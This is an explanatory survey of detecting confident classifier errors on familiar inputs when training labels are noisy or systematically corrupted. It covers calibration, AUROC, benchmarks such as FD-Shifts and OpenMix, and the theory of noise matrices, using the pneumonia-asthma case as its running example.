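# Detecting confident errors on familiar inputs when the training data are biased or corrupted

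## Basic terms: familiar inputs, calibration and corrupted data

A machine-learned predictor is a program fitted to past examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's chart, and returns an answer. Most predictors also return a number that people read as a measure of how far to trust the answer. Operators can therefore try to catch bad answers by watching for inputs unlike the training examples or for answers with low numbers. Neither method helps when the predictor gives a wrong answer with a high number on an input that resembles its training examples, which can happen if those examples were wrong or one-sided.

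*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known case from pneumonia care. In the mid-1990s, a large project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the systems tested produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia than patients in general. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that fewer of them died. Their risk is much higher without hospital care, so sending them home because of the prediction would take away the treatment that had made them look safe.

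An asthmatic with pneumonia is a familiar input. Asthma is one of 46 features in the project's dataset of 14,199 patients, and a logistic regression learned the same pattern from it as the rules did. So did the additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the data two decades later. The project's neural networks were more accurate, but nobody could see what they had learned. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, worried about what else they might have learned, and did not use them on patients. The paper does not report how confident any model was about a given asthmatic. But 10.86% of the patients in the dataset died, so a model that predicts a below-average risk of death for a patient is predicting a chance of survival above 89%.

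Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the question it is meant to answer. In slides titled *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use and in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they will get, whereas a doctor deciding on admission wants to know what would happen without that care. The recorded label is the answer written in the dataset, and the true label is the correct answer to the question at hand.

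### Familiar or not, right or wrong

An input is familiar (the literature says in-distribution) if it comes from the same distribution as the training inputs. Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different one. Error detection is the task of deciding whether a particular prediction is wrong, whatever the input. Crossing familiarity with correctness gives four cases:

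| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Both detectors should accept | Novelty detector should accept, error detector should flag |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Novelty detector should flag, error detector should accept | Both detectors should flag |

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, formally distinguish error detection from novelty detection. A perfect error detector flags an input x exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x), where f(x) is the prediction and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A perfect novelty detector flags x exactly when x lies outside the training distribution, whatever the prediction. Replacing the predictor with a better one therefore changes which inputs the error detector should flag, but not which inputs the novelty detector should flag.

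The two goals conflict in two cells of the table. When the input is unfamiliar but the prediction is right, the novelty detector rejects a usable answer. It also lets through wrong predictions on familiar inputs, even when it works as designed. In most of the tests that Guérin and colleagues ran, even a simulated perfect novelty detector missed more than 7% of the errors. A model can be wrong even on the data it was trained on, and one image classifier in their experiments misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures in its training set.

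Confidence can also mislead on unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is shown an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may assign it to one of them with high confidence. No prediction can be right because "airplane" is not one of the classes, so the cell for unfamiliar inputs with right predictions is empty. A novelty detector could flag the airplane because it is unlike the training data, but the asthmatic is a familiar input and gives the detector no such basis for a flag.

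The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is partly a matter of choice. Guérin and colleagues took a classifier of small photographs that was right 93.7% of the time and brightened the test images in steps. Accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the images stopped being familiar. They recommend judging safety monitors by the errors they catch, partly because errors, unlike novelty, are sharply defined and can be counted by anyone with a labelled dataset. This is a good argument as long as the labels are correct, and their definitions assume that every training label equals the correct label, Ω(x). If some labels are wrong, counting disagreements with the dataset no longer gives the number of errors.

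Both tasks go by several names. Error detection on familiar inputs is also called misclassification detection, failure prediction or selective classification, as *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) notes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated the two tasks as related problems and tried one score on both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposed giving each task its own score and threshold, to decide first whether the input is familiar and then, if it is, whether to trust the label.

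### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is right. The most common one comes from the softmax function, which turns a neural network's raw outputs into a positive number for each class, with all the numbers summing to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest number, and that number is the confidence score.

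Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are right. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the predictions made with confidence p are right with probability p. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Nobody can check this at every value of p with finitely many cases, so in practice researchers sort predictions into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

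ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in group m, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence within that group. Suppose a predictor makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6 confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10.

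Calibration concerns averages over groups, so good calibration does not identify which predictions in a group are wrong. A predictor that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones because they all get the same score. A badly calibrated predictor can still separate them. Suppose another predictor, also right 80% of the time, reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.5 whenever it is wrong. A threshold between the two values catches every error, yet with bins a tenth wide, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42, which is very high. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the general point that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, and that picking out errors takes only ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a milder case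 in practice, where softmax scores corresponded poorly to real probabilities but still tended to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, it equals the chance that a random right prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Giving every prediction a confidence of 0.8 yields an AUROC of 0.5. The 200 predictions in the ECE example have an AUROC of about 0.55, since 30 of the 70 errors are in the high-confidence group. Papers on novelty detection also report an AUROC, but it compares familiar with unfamiliar inputs, and a high value does not guarantee a high value for error detection.

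The risk-coverage curve describes a predictor that may abstain, answering only when its score reaches a threshold. The answer rate, called coverage in the literature, is the share of inputs that get an answer, and the risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Moving the threshold traces out the curve. In the same example, answering everything gives a risk of 35%, while answering only when the score reaches 0.9 halves the answer rate and lowers the risk only to 30%. If the scores ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, the predictor could answer 65% of inputs with no errors.

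Jaeger and colleagues prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, to AUROC because it takes accuracy into account along with ranking. Some methods for producing confidence scores change the predictor during training. If the change adds new errors that are easy to spot, AUROC goes up even though the predictor has got worse.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Two kinds of uncertainty can justify low confidence in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. For example, two pneumonia patients may match on all 46 features, yet one dies and the other recovers. Data on more such patients would not resolve this uncertainty, though a more informative measurement might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If only three patients in the data have a rare condition, the estimate for them is unreliable, and more cases would improve it.

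High aleatoric uncertainty is easy to confuse with novelty. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog may be a familiar input with high aleatoric uncertainty, but a novelty detector based on low confidence will tend to flag it. Li, Lu and colleagues describe this as conflating uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about where the input came from.

Language models make some errors when they are uncertain and others when they are certain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students who guess at hard exam questions because a guess earns more than a blank. A model that guesses this way is uncertain even if its answer does not show it, and a suitable score might reveal the uncertainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that models make with certainty. They picked trivia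 questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, put them inside a different prompt (a child asking for help with a school project, for instance), and collected the resulting wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%. Simhi and colleagues tested small models from 2024, and it is hard to say how familiar the altered prompts were to them. But the same models had answered the plain questions correctly, so a missing fact cannot explain the errors, and bad data are evidently not the only source of confident mistakes.

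The asthma error fits neither kind of uncertainty well. The records on asthmatics were not especially noisy and, as far as one can tell, not especially scarce, but they consistently supported an answer that was wrong for the purpose.

### Kinds of corruption

Label noise is the most studied kind of data corruption. It comes from inattention, mis-clicks, limited expertise, crowd-sourcing and automated annotation, and from images that are ambiguous to any annotator. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) distinguishes three models of label noise, which a dataset of cats and dogs can illustrate.

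- Uniform noise: every label has the same chance of being wrong, say 10%, regardless of the picture.
- Class-dependent noise: annotators mark 20% of cats as dogs but only 2% of dogs as cats, and any cat is as likely to suffer as any other. A noise matrix is the table of these probabilities, with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded class.
- Input-dependent noise: the chance of a wrong label depends on the picture as well as the class. Annotators might get ordinary cats right and mark nearly every hairless cat as a dog.

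From here on, random label noise means either the uniform or the class-dependent form. The hairless cats are an example of systematic corruption, where the labels on a recognisable kind of input are wrong in the same way. Random noise gives similar pictures conflicting labels, which is a sign that something is wrong, but there is no such conflict when the hairless cats are all labelled "dog". The formal treatment comes later.

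Humblot-Renaux and colleagues regard the input-dependent model as the best description of real annotation errors, since some classes and some images are mislabelled more often than others. The amount of noise also depends on how one collects the labels. Crowd workers relabelled a standard set of 50,000 training images, with three people labelling each image. Taking the majority vote left 9% of the labels wrong, taking one of the three at random left 17%, and deliberately taking the worst left 40%.

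Data can also mislead when every label is accurate. Unrepresentative sampling means that the mix of cases in the data differs from the mix the predictor will be used on, as when a hospital's records include few patients from one district. A misleading correlation (or spurious correlation) is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. Asthma is an example. The deaths and recoveries in the pneumonia records were real, but the link between asthma and survival did not carry over. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same of chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk.

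Poisoning is deliberate corruption of training data. An attacker may change labels, inputs or both. Poisoning differs from other corruption in that the attacker chooses the pattern, which can be as narrow and consistent as they like.

### Where corruption strikes

Developers normally divide labelled data into three sets. They fit the predictor to the training data and use the validation data to make choices such as when to stop training or where to set the threshold for abstaining. They can also recalibrate the predictor at this stage. The methods that Guo and colleagues compare adjust a trained network's confidence scores using a held-out labelled set, on the assumption that this set comes from the same distribution as the test data. Developers then measure the result on the test data.

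Corrupted training labels can cause a predictor to learn the wrong answer. Corrupted validation labels harm even a predictor trained on clean data, because a threshold set to leave 5% errors actually leaves 5% disagreement with the recorded labels. Corrupted test labels affect only what people believe about the predictor and its scores.

In the ECE example, 70 of the 100 predictions at 0.9 are right by the true label. Suppose that for 20 of the 30 errors, the recorded label contains the same mistake as the prediction. By the recorded labels, 90 of the 100 predictions are now right and the ECE falls from 0.10 to zero, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated to anyone who has only those labels. This requires the errors in the predictions and the labels to coincide, as one would expect if the same annotators, with the same blind spot, had labelled all three sets.

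Experimenters avoid the problem by keeping a small set of trusted labels, checked by a process independent of the one that produced the training labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, for example, used noisy labels only for training and clean ones for validation and testing. Their results therefore isolate the effect of bad training labels, but a developer whose validation and test labels come from the same source as the training labels faces harder conditions.

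## Comparisons on clean data: finding errors and finding novelty

Even with good labels, a score that detects unfamiliar inputs well may detect errors poorly, and vice versa. The comparisons below use standard datasets with no deliberately added label errors. The researchers assume the recorded labels are true and count a prediction as right if it matches its label.

### The maximum softmax probability

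Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum softmax probability, which is the softmax score of the predicted class. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and 0.82 on film reviews classified as positive or negative. Across the three image tasks, the more errors a classifier made, the worse the score separated them from correct predictions.

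The classifier's confidence averaged 86% on digits it misclassified and 91% on random noise. Ranking inputs by confidence still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

The same score was good at detecting novelty when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data. It separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It was much worse at detecting novelty for a program that labels words in newspaper text as nouns, verbs and so on. It separated the program's right labels from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96, but it separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 0.61, and the average confidence on the weblog words was 93%. Weblog English is close to newspaper English, so much of that confidence may have been justified. A novelty test can't show whether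 it was, because it doesn't check whether the labels were right.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Researchers later proposed many scores meant to improve on this one. Jaeger and colleagues compared some of them in a benchmark called FD-Shifts and made three criticisms of how the field had tested them.

Four research communities (error detection, selective classification, uncertainty estimation and novelty detection) claim the same practical goal but use different metrics and rarely test against each other's methods. Their tests also cover few of the reasons why classifiers fail. Work on errors mostly uses test data from the training distribution, while work on novelty uses inputs from new classes. This leaves out changes that keep the label the same, such as blur or an unfamiliar breed of a known animal.

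The remaining criticism is close to that of Guérin and colleagues. Novelty researchers label each test input by whether it is unfamiliar (an outlier label), while Jaeger and colleagues argue for labeling it by whether the prediction is wrong (a failure label). In their example, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears is shown an ape of a breed missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether this picture is an outlier, but not about whether the classifier answered "ape".

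Their preferred metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all thresholds. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate how much probability the classifier gives to the correct class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better AUROC for errors than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. But by their preferred metric, dropout did better on CIFAR-100, with an average error rate of 6.7% against 7.3% for ConfidNet, because training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate.

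The benchmark covered six image datasets, including wildlife camera pictures and biomedical images, and two types of network. Jaeger and colleagues tested each classifier on familiar data and on some mix of damaged images, unseen sub-classes and entirely new classes. Softmax scores, plain or averaged over dropout runs, were best or close to best on everything except new classes. For example, on the wildlife pictures, a convolutional network had an average risk of 6.2% with the plain softmax score, 5.3% with dropout, 9.0% with the maximum logit (the largest raw output before the softmax function) and 14.3% with ConfidNet.

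Adding images from new classes to the test could reverse the ranking of two scores. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's internal features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how widely the features spread in each direction. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, its average risk on familiar data was 2.1%, higher than the 1.4% for plain softmax. When the test also included images from the classes of CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had the lower risk, at 21.9% against 23.8%.

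The biomedical images fit the overall finding less well. With the convolutional network, the average risk on familiar data was 1.0% for plain softmax, 0.5% for ConfidNet and 0.4% for DeepGamblers, which trains the network with an option to abstain. On the shifted version of the data, the risk for DeepGamblers rose to 21.8%, compared with 14.3% for plain softmax and 13.2% for ConfidNet. Results on this dataset varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten of them. One dataset with such variable results is weak evidence about medical images, but it shows that a specialised score can beat softmax on familiar inputs and lose that advantage when the inputs change.

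Some earlier comparisons probably understated how good softmax is because of rounding. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, very confident predictions all round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949 without any change to the network.

FD-Shifts also included measures designed to isolate aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. If they worked as intended, the aleatoric measure should do better on familiar data and the epistemic one on new classes. The aleatoric measure was generally better on familiar data, but the epistemic one was not generally better under distribution shift. The label "epistemic" is therefore weak evidence that a score will catch errors caused by missing knowledge.

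### Calibration without better ranking

Calibration and ranking are independent in principle, as the earlier examples showed. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* measured what happens to ranking when researchers use popular methods to improve calibration. Three of these methods change how the network is trained:

- Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to a slightly smaller number and spreads the rest over the other classes.
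- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with correspondingly blended labels.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently and correctly.

With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, focal loss improved calibration, cutting the ECE from 0.150 to 0.057, but did not improve error detection. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions went from 0.849 to 0.846. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.814 and raised the average risk from 1.0% to 2.6%, though accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Mixup lowered the AUROC to 0.862 while slightly improving accuracy. Ranking got worse in most of the tests, but there were exceptions, such as focal loss on CIFAR-10, which raised the AUROC to 0.907.

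The paper's explanation is that these methods reduce overconfidence by pushing down the confidence of all predictions, including the right ones. That brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it also erases information about which inputs were hard. A standard decomposition of prediction error makes the point precisely:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Calibration loss comes from stated probabilities that don't match observed frequencies. Grouping loss arises when predictions with the same score have different true chances of being right. Irreducible loss comes from randomness in the outcome. Suppose a predictor reports 0.8 for every input, but its true chance of being right is 1.0 on half the inputs and 0.6 on the other half. It is right 80% of the time, so the calibration loss is zero. With squared error as the loss, the grouping loss is 0.04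 and the irreducible loss is 0.12. Recalibration cannot remove the grouping loss, because that would require different scores for the two halves. In the paper's estimate, label smoothing improved calibration but increased grouping loss.

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax function. A larger T lowers the confidence of every prediction. With two classes, this can't change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two raw outputs, and dividing every gap by the same number preserves their order. With more classes, confidence depends on several gaps, so the ranking can change, though the effect was small in practice. Choosing T on validation data lowered the AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to 0.892. Even choosing T on the test data, which no real user could do, raised it only to 0.909.

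### Different rules for rejecting errors and novelty

Methods for novelty detection caused larger drops in error detection performance. On CIFAR-100 with the same network, the maximum logit lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.849 to 0.777, and ODIN, another novelty score, lowered it to 0.690. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* attributes the conflict to the different rules that an ideal detector would follow for finding errors and for finding novelty.

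For errors, suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. The chance that the best available answer is wrong is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. It is worth answering as long as this chance is no greater than c, which gives a rule known as Chow's rule:

answer if max P(y | x) ≥ 1 − c

For novelty, the ideal detector compares how likely the input is under the familiar and unfamiliar distributions. If π is the share of familiar inputs, the rule is:

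accept if p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) / π

The novelty rule ignores the classes, and Chow's rule does not account for unfamiliar inputs. The paper illustrates the difference with two bell-shaped classes on a line. Suppose the classes have equally many members, centres at −2 and 2, and a standard deviation of 1. At 0, halfway between the centres, each class has a probability of 0.5, so an error detector should reject the input. At 2, the right-hand class has a probability of 0.9997. At 10, its probability is even closer to 1, so Chow's rule accepts the input. But this input is eight standard deviations from the nearest centre and almost certainly novel, so a novelty detector should reject it.

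The two rules can still agree on inputs that lie between the classes. Such inputs are hard to classify and may also be unfamiliar, since few training examples lie there. This explains how the maximum softmax probability can work reasonably well for both tasks, and why it fails on novel inputs far out on one side.

Chow's rule also assumes that the true class probabilities are known. A real network only estimates them from its training labels, so even when applied correctly, the rule can accept an error if those labels make the estimates wrong.

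### Training on outliers

A developer might try to improve both tasks by showing the network some unfamiliar inputs during training. One method, outlier exposure, uses images from outside the known classes and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on CIFAR-10, using 300,000 random images as outliers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, outlier exposure reduced the share of novel inputs that a wide residual network accepted from 40.8% to 3.5%, averaged over six novelty datasets.

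Outlier exposure did not help detect errors. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, the share of wrong predictions accepted rose from 30.2% to 38.8%. The AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed on CIFAR-10, but fell from 0.885 to 0.864 on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowers confidence in correct predictions and makes each class's internal features cluster more tightly. Tighter clusters leave more room around them for novel inputs. But a misclassified familiar input usually lies in or near the wrong class's cluster, and tightening that cluster makes the input harder to distinguish from the correctly classified members.

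Their own method, OpenMix, adds an extra class for outliers and trains the network on blends of outliers and ordinary training images. A blend that is 70% cat gets a label that is 70% "cat" and 30% "outlier". The blends are meant to teach the network to be unsure on examples closer to the familiar data than pure outliers are. With the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the share of errors that got through fell to 22.1%, and accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.2%. Both parts seem necessary. On the 110-layer network, the extra class alone raised the AUROC for errors from 0.901 to 0.912, and blending without the extra class lowered it to 0.871, but the combination raised it to 0.921.

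At test time, OpenMix still uses the maximum softmax probability over the original classes as its confidence score. Its gains come from training a network whose softmax outputs are more informative, so they don't contradict the FD-Shifts finding about scores. Similarly, in FD-Shifts, the softmax score of the convolutional network trained with DeepGamblers did best on familiar data in three of the six datasets.

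### Label uncertainty and novelty

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment of this kind can make a classifier detect novelty reliably, because uncertainty about the label can be high on familiar inputs and low on novel ones.

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably carry more than one label. Classifiers tend to be unsure about these pictures even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared these pictures with pictures from new classes, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. For error detection, though, low confidence on such a picture is reasonable, because the classifier may predict a different object from the one in the recorded label.

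Scores based on a network's features can fail, as can scores based on its confidence. Li and colleagues trained a network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Dogs and cats are easy to tell apart, but the network was not trained to do so. The features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks are largely ones that dogs share, so the network placed dogs in almost the same region of its feature space as cats.

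A better distance measure might still extract useful information from such features. To see how much, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a simple linear classifier that gets labelled examples of both familiar and novel features, and tested it on further examples. A real novelty detector has no access to novel examples in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet pictures from a difficult set of new classes. With the largest network they tried, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 0.05 below the perfect score of 1. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a more flexible oracle might find differences that the linear one missed. But the dog experiment shows that a classifier can discard the information a detector would need.

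Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from novel images improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose them in advance.

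Measuring epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem either. This is uncertainty about the model's parameters, and it shrinks as familiar training data are added, even though novel inputs remain just as novel. Li and colleagues showed this using a model with a probability distribution over its last-layer weights. As they added familiar training data, the model's novelty detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

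They found similar failures in language. A model that decides whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own test data. Thresholds on uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly. Accepting those examples would be correct for error detection, even though it would count as a failure of novelty detection.

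### Can one score serve both tasks?

The OpenMix results are the most direct evidence against the view that the two tasks need separate scores. With the wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, OpenMix beat the plain softmax baseline on both tasks, with an AUROC of 0.948 against 0.931 for errors and 0.969 against 0.923 for novelty. Outlier exposure was still better at novelty, with 0.986.

A later comparison, *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), found that this double improvement depends on the data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the novel data, OpenMix was still better than softmax at finding errors on all three convolutional networks, but it was worse at finding novelty on two of them. The table gives AUROC values for the 110-layer network. LogitNorm is a novelty method that fixes the overall size of the raw outputs during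 training. FMFP, a training method from the group behind OpenMix, looks for weights where small changes make little difference. Typicalness-aware learning, the paper's own method, puts less pressure on the network to become certain about unusual training images.

| Method | Right vs wrong (familiar inputs) | Familiar vs novel | Right vs wrong or novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.841 | 0.746 | 0.840 |
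| Maximum logit | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.836 |
| LogitNorm | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.878 |
| OpenMix | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.803 |
| FMFP | 0.872 | 0.750 | 0.849 |
| Typicalness-aware learning | 0.854 | 0.803 | 0.879 |

These figures differ from the FD-Shifts ranking in that three of the training methods find errors better than the ordinary network with its softmax score, FMFP by a clear margin. The two methods designed for novelty still do worse than softmax on errors. Typicalness-aware learning improves on softmax in all three columns, which supports the case for a single score, though the evidence comes from the paper that proposed the method.

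The last column depends heavily on the mix of test images, which here was half familiar and half novel. Since the networks got about 70% to 75% of the familiar images right, nearly four in five of the cases to reject were novel. A method can therefore do well in this column while being poor at finding errors, as LogitNorm does. With one novel image for every hundred familiar ones, the same results would imply a combined AUROC of about 0.80 for LogitNorm and 0.84 for softmax, reversing their order. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* argues that most inputs to a deployed system come from known classes. If so, the first column is the better guide.

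Even the improved methods miss many errors on familiar inputs when nobody has corrupted the training labels. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a softmax-score threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 30% to 43% of the errors on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 57% to 66% on the harder CIFAR-100. With OpenMix, accepting 95% of correct predictions meant accepting 22% to 40% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and 55% to 64% on CIFAR-100.

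## Theory: what a predictor can learn from a corrupted record

In the comparisons so far, we treated the recorded labels as true. Training works the same way when some of them are false, so a predictor learns to match the recorded labels, including the errors. The amount of harm this does depends on which examples are mislabeled.

### The probability of the recorded label

Developers usually train classifiers by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the recorded label. Take a group of inputs that the predictor cannot tell apart, and let q be the share of them with recorded label 1. If the predictor gives label 1 a probability of s, its average loss on the group is:

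L(s) = −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s)

The slope of this curve, −q/s + (1 − q)/(1 − s), is zero only at s = q, where the loss is lowest. If 80 of 100 identical charts are recorded as label 1, an output of 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.50 and an output of 0.99 gives 0.93, whatever the true labels are. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output approaches the probability of the recorded label, although real networks can depart from this by memorising individual labels.

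Now suppose that each label flips with the same probability e, and let p be the probability that the true label is 1. A recorded 1 is either a true 1 that stayed the same or a true 0 that flipped, so:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the inverse:

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, an input whose true label is certainly 1 has q = 0.8. The predictor still gives the right answer for such inputs, but its confidence is only 0.8, which is calibrated to the recorded labels but underconfident for the true ones.

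The first formula can be rewritten as q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so the flips shrink every input's distance from ½ by the same factor. As long as e is below ½, the inputs keep the same order by confidence. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions, as judged by the true label, also stays the same. At e = ½, every q is ½ and the records contain no information about the truth.

### Noise matrices

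Flip rates can also differ between classes, as with the annotators of cats and dogs described earlier. Their noise matrix is:

| | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| **True cat** | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **True dog** | 0.02 | 0.98 |

T is the matrix whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the chance that true class i gets recorded label j. The probability of recorded label j is qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢTᵢⱼ. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives this relation for two classes under a family of training objectives, so it is not specific to log loss. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a version in which both flip rates can vary by input.

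Unequal flip rates can change how the predictor ranks pictures by confidence. Suppose 20% of cats are recorded as dogs and 2% of dogs as cats. A picture that is certainly a cat gets a confidence of 0.80, while one that is a dog with probability 0.8 gets 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.824, so the predictor is more confident about the less certain picture. Unequal flip rates also change some answers. If a picture is a cat with probability 0.55, the recorded label is "dog" with probability 0.551, so the predictor answers "dog".

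Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out when noise leaves the best answer unchanged. If the input determines the true label, the best answer stays the same as long as the true class is more likely to be recorded than any other class at every input. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, nearly 90% of the labels can be wrong, because the true class still gets slightly more than 10% of the labels and each other class slightly less. In their test on handwritten digits, a small network's accuracy held up until about that point and then fell sharply. If the input leaves the true label uncertain, the guarantee requires errors to be spread evenly over the wrong classes, though the amount of noise may vary between inputs.

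Even that kind of noise can change which inputs get the higher confidence. Suppose annotators flip 20% of the labels on one kind of input, where the true label is certain, and none on another, where p = 0.85. The predictor's confidence is then 0.80 on the certain inputs and 0.85 on the uncertain ones. Menon and colleagues showed that if the flip rate at an input is f, a threshold of t on the true probability corresponds to t + f(1 − 2t) on the recorded one. An operator who wants answers only when p is above 0.9 would therefore need a threshold of 0.74 on the first kind of input and 0.9 on the second. Only a threshold of ½ is the same at every flip rate, so a predictor can give the right answers and still lack a usable rule for abstaining.

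Menon and colleagues proved a more favourable result for noise that is heaviest on the hardest inputs, as one might expect from human annotators. Under some further conditions, such noise preserves the order of inputs by their probability of being in class 1.

### Wrong labels concentrated in one group

Systematic corruption can reverse the best answer. Suppose a recognisable group makes up 5% of inputs. The true label in this group is always 1, but 90% of its records have label 0. On all other inputs the records are accurate, and the predictor is right 95% of the time with 0.95 confidence. Within the group, q is 0.1, so the predictor answers 0 with 0.9 confidence.

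| | Share of inputs | Confidence | Right by recorded label | Right by true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group** | 5% | 0.90 | 90% | 0% |
| **Other inputs** | 95% | 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| **All inputs** | 100% | 0.9475 | 94.75% | 90.25% |

This predictor is perfectly calibrated against the recorded labels, with an ECE of zero. Its ECE against the true labels is 0.045, all of it from the group, where the predictor is always wrong. The wrong labels make up only 4.5% of the dataset. If they were scattered at random over all inputs, they would lower the predictor's confidence slightly and change none of its answers.

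In this example, a threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 happens to reject the whole group. But the predictor's confidence on the group depends on how consistently annotators make the mistake. If 98% of the group's records had label 0, the predictor would answer 0 with 0.98 confidence, higher than its confidence in any correct answer. The AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions by the true label would fall from 0.76 to 0.24, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy measured against the records would rise from 94.75% to 95.15%.

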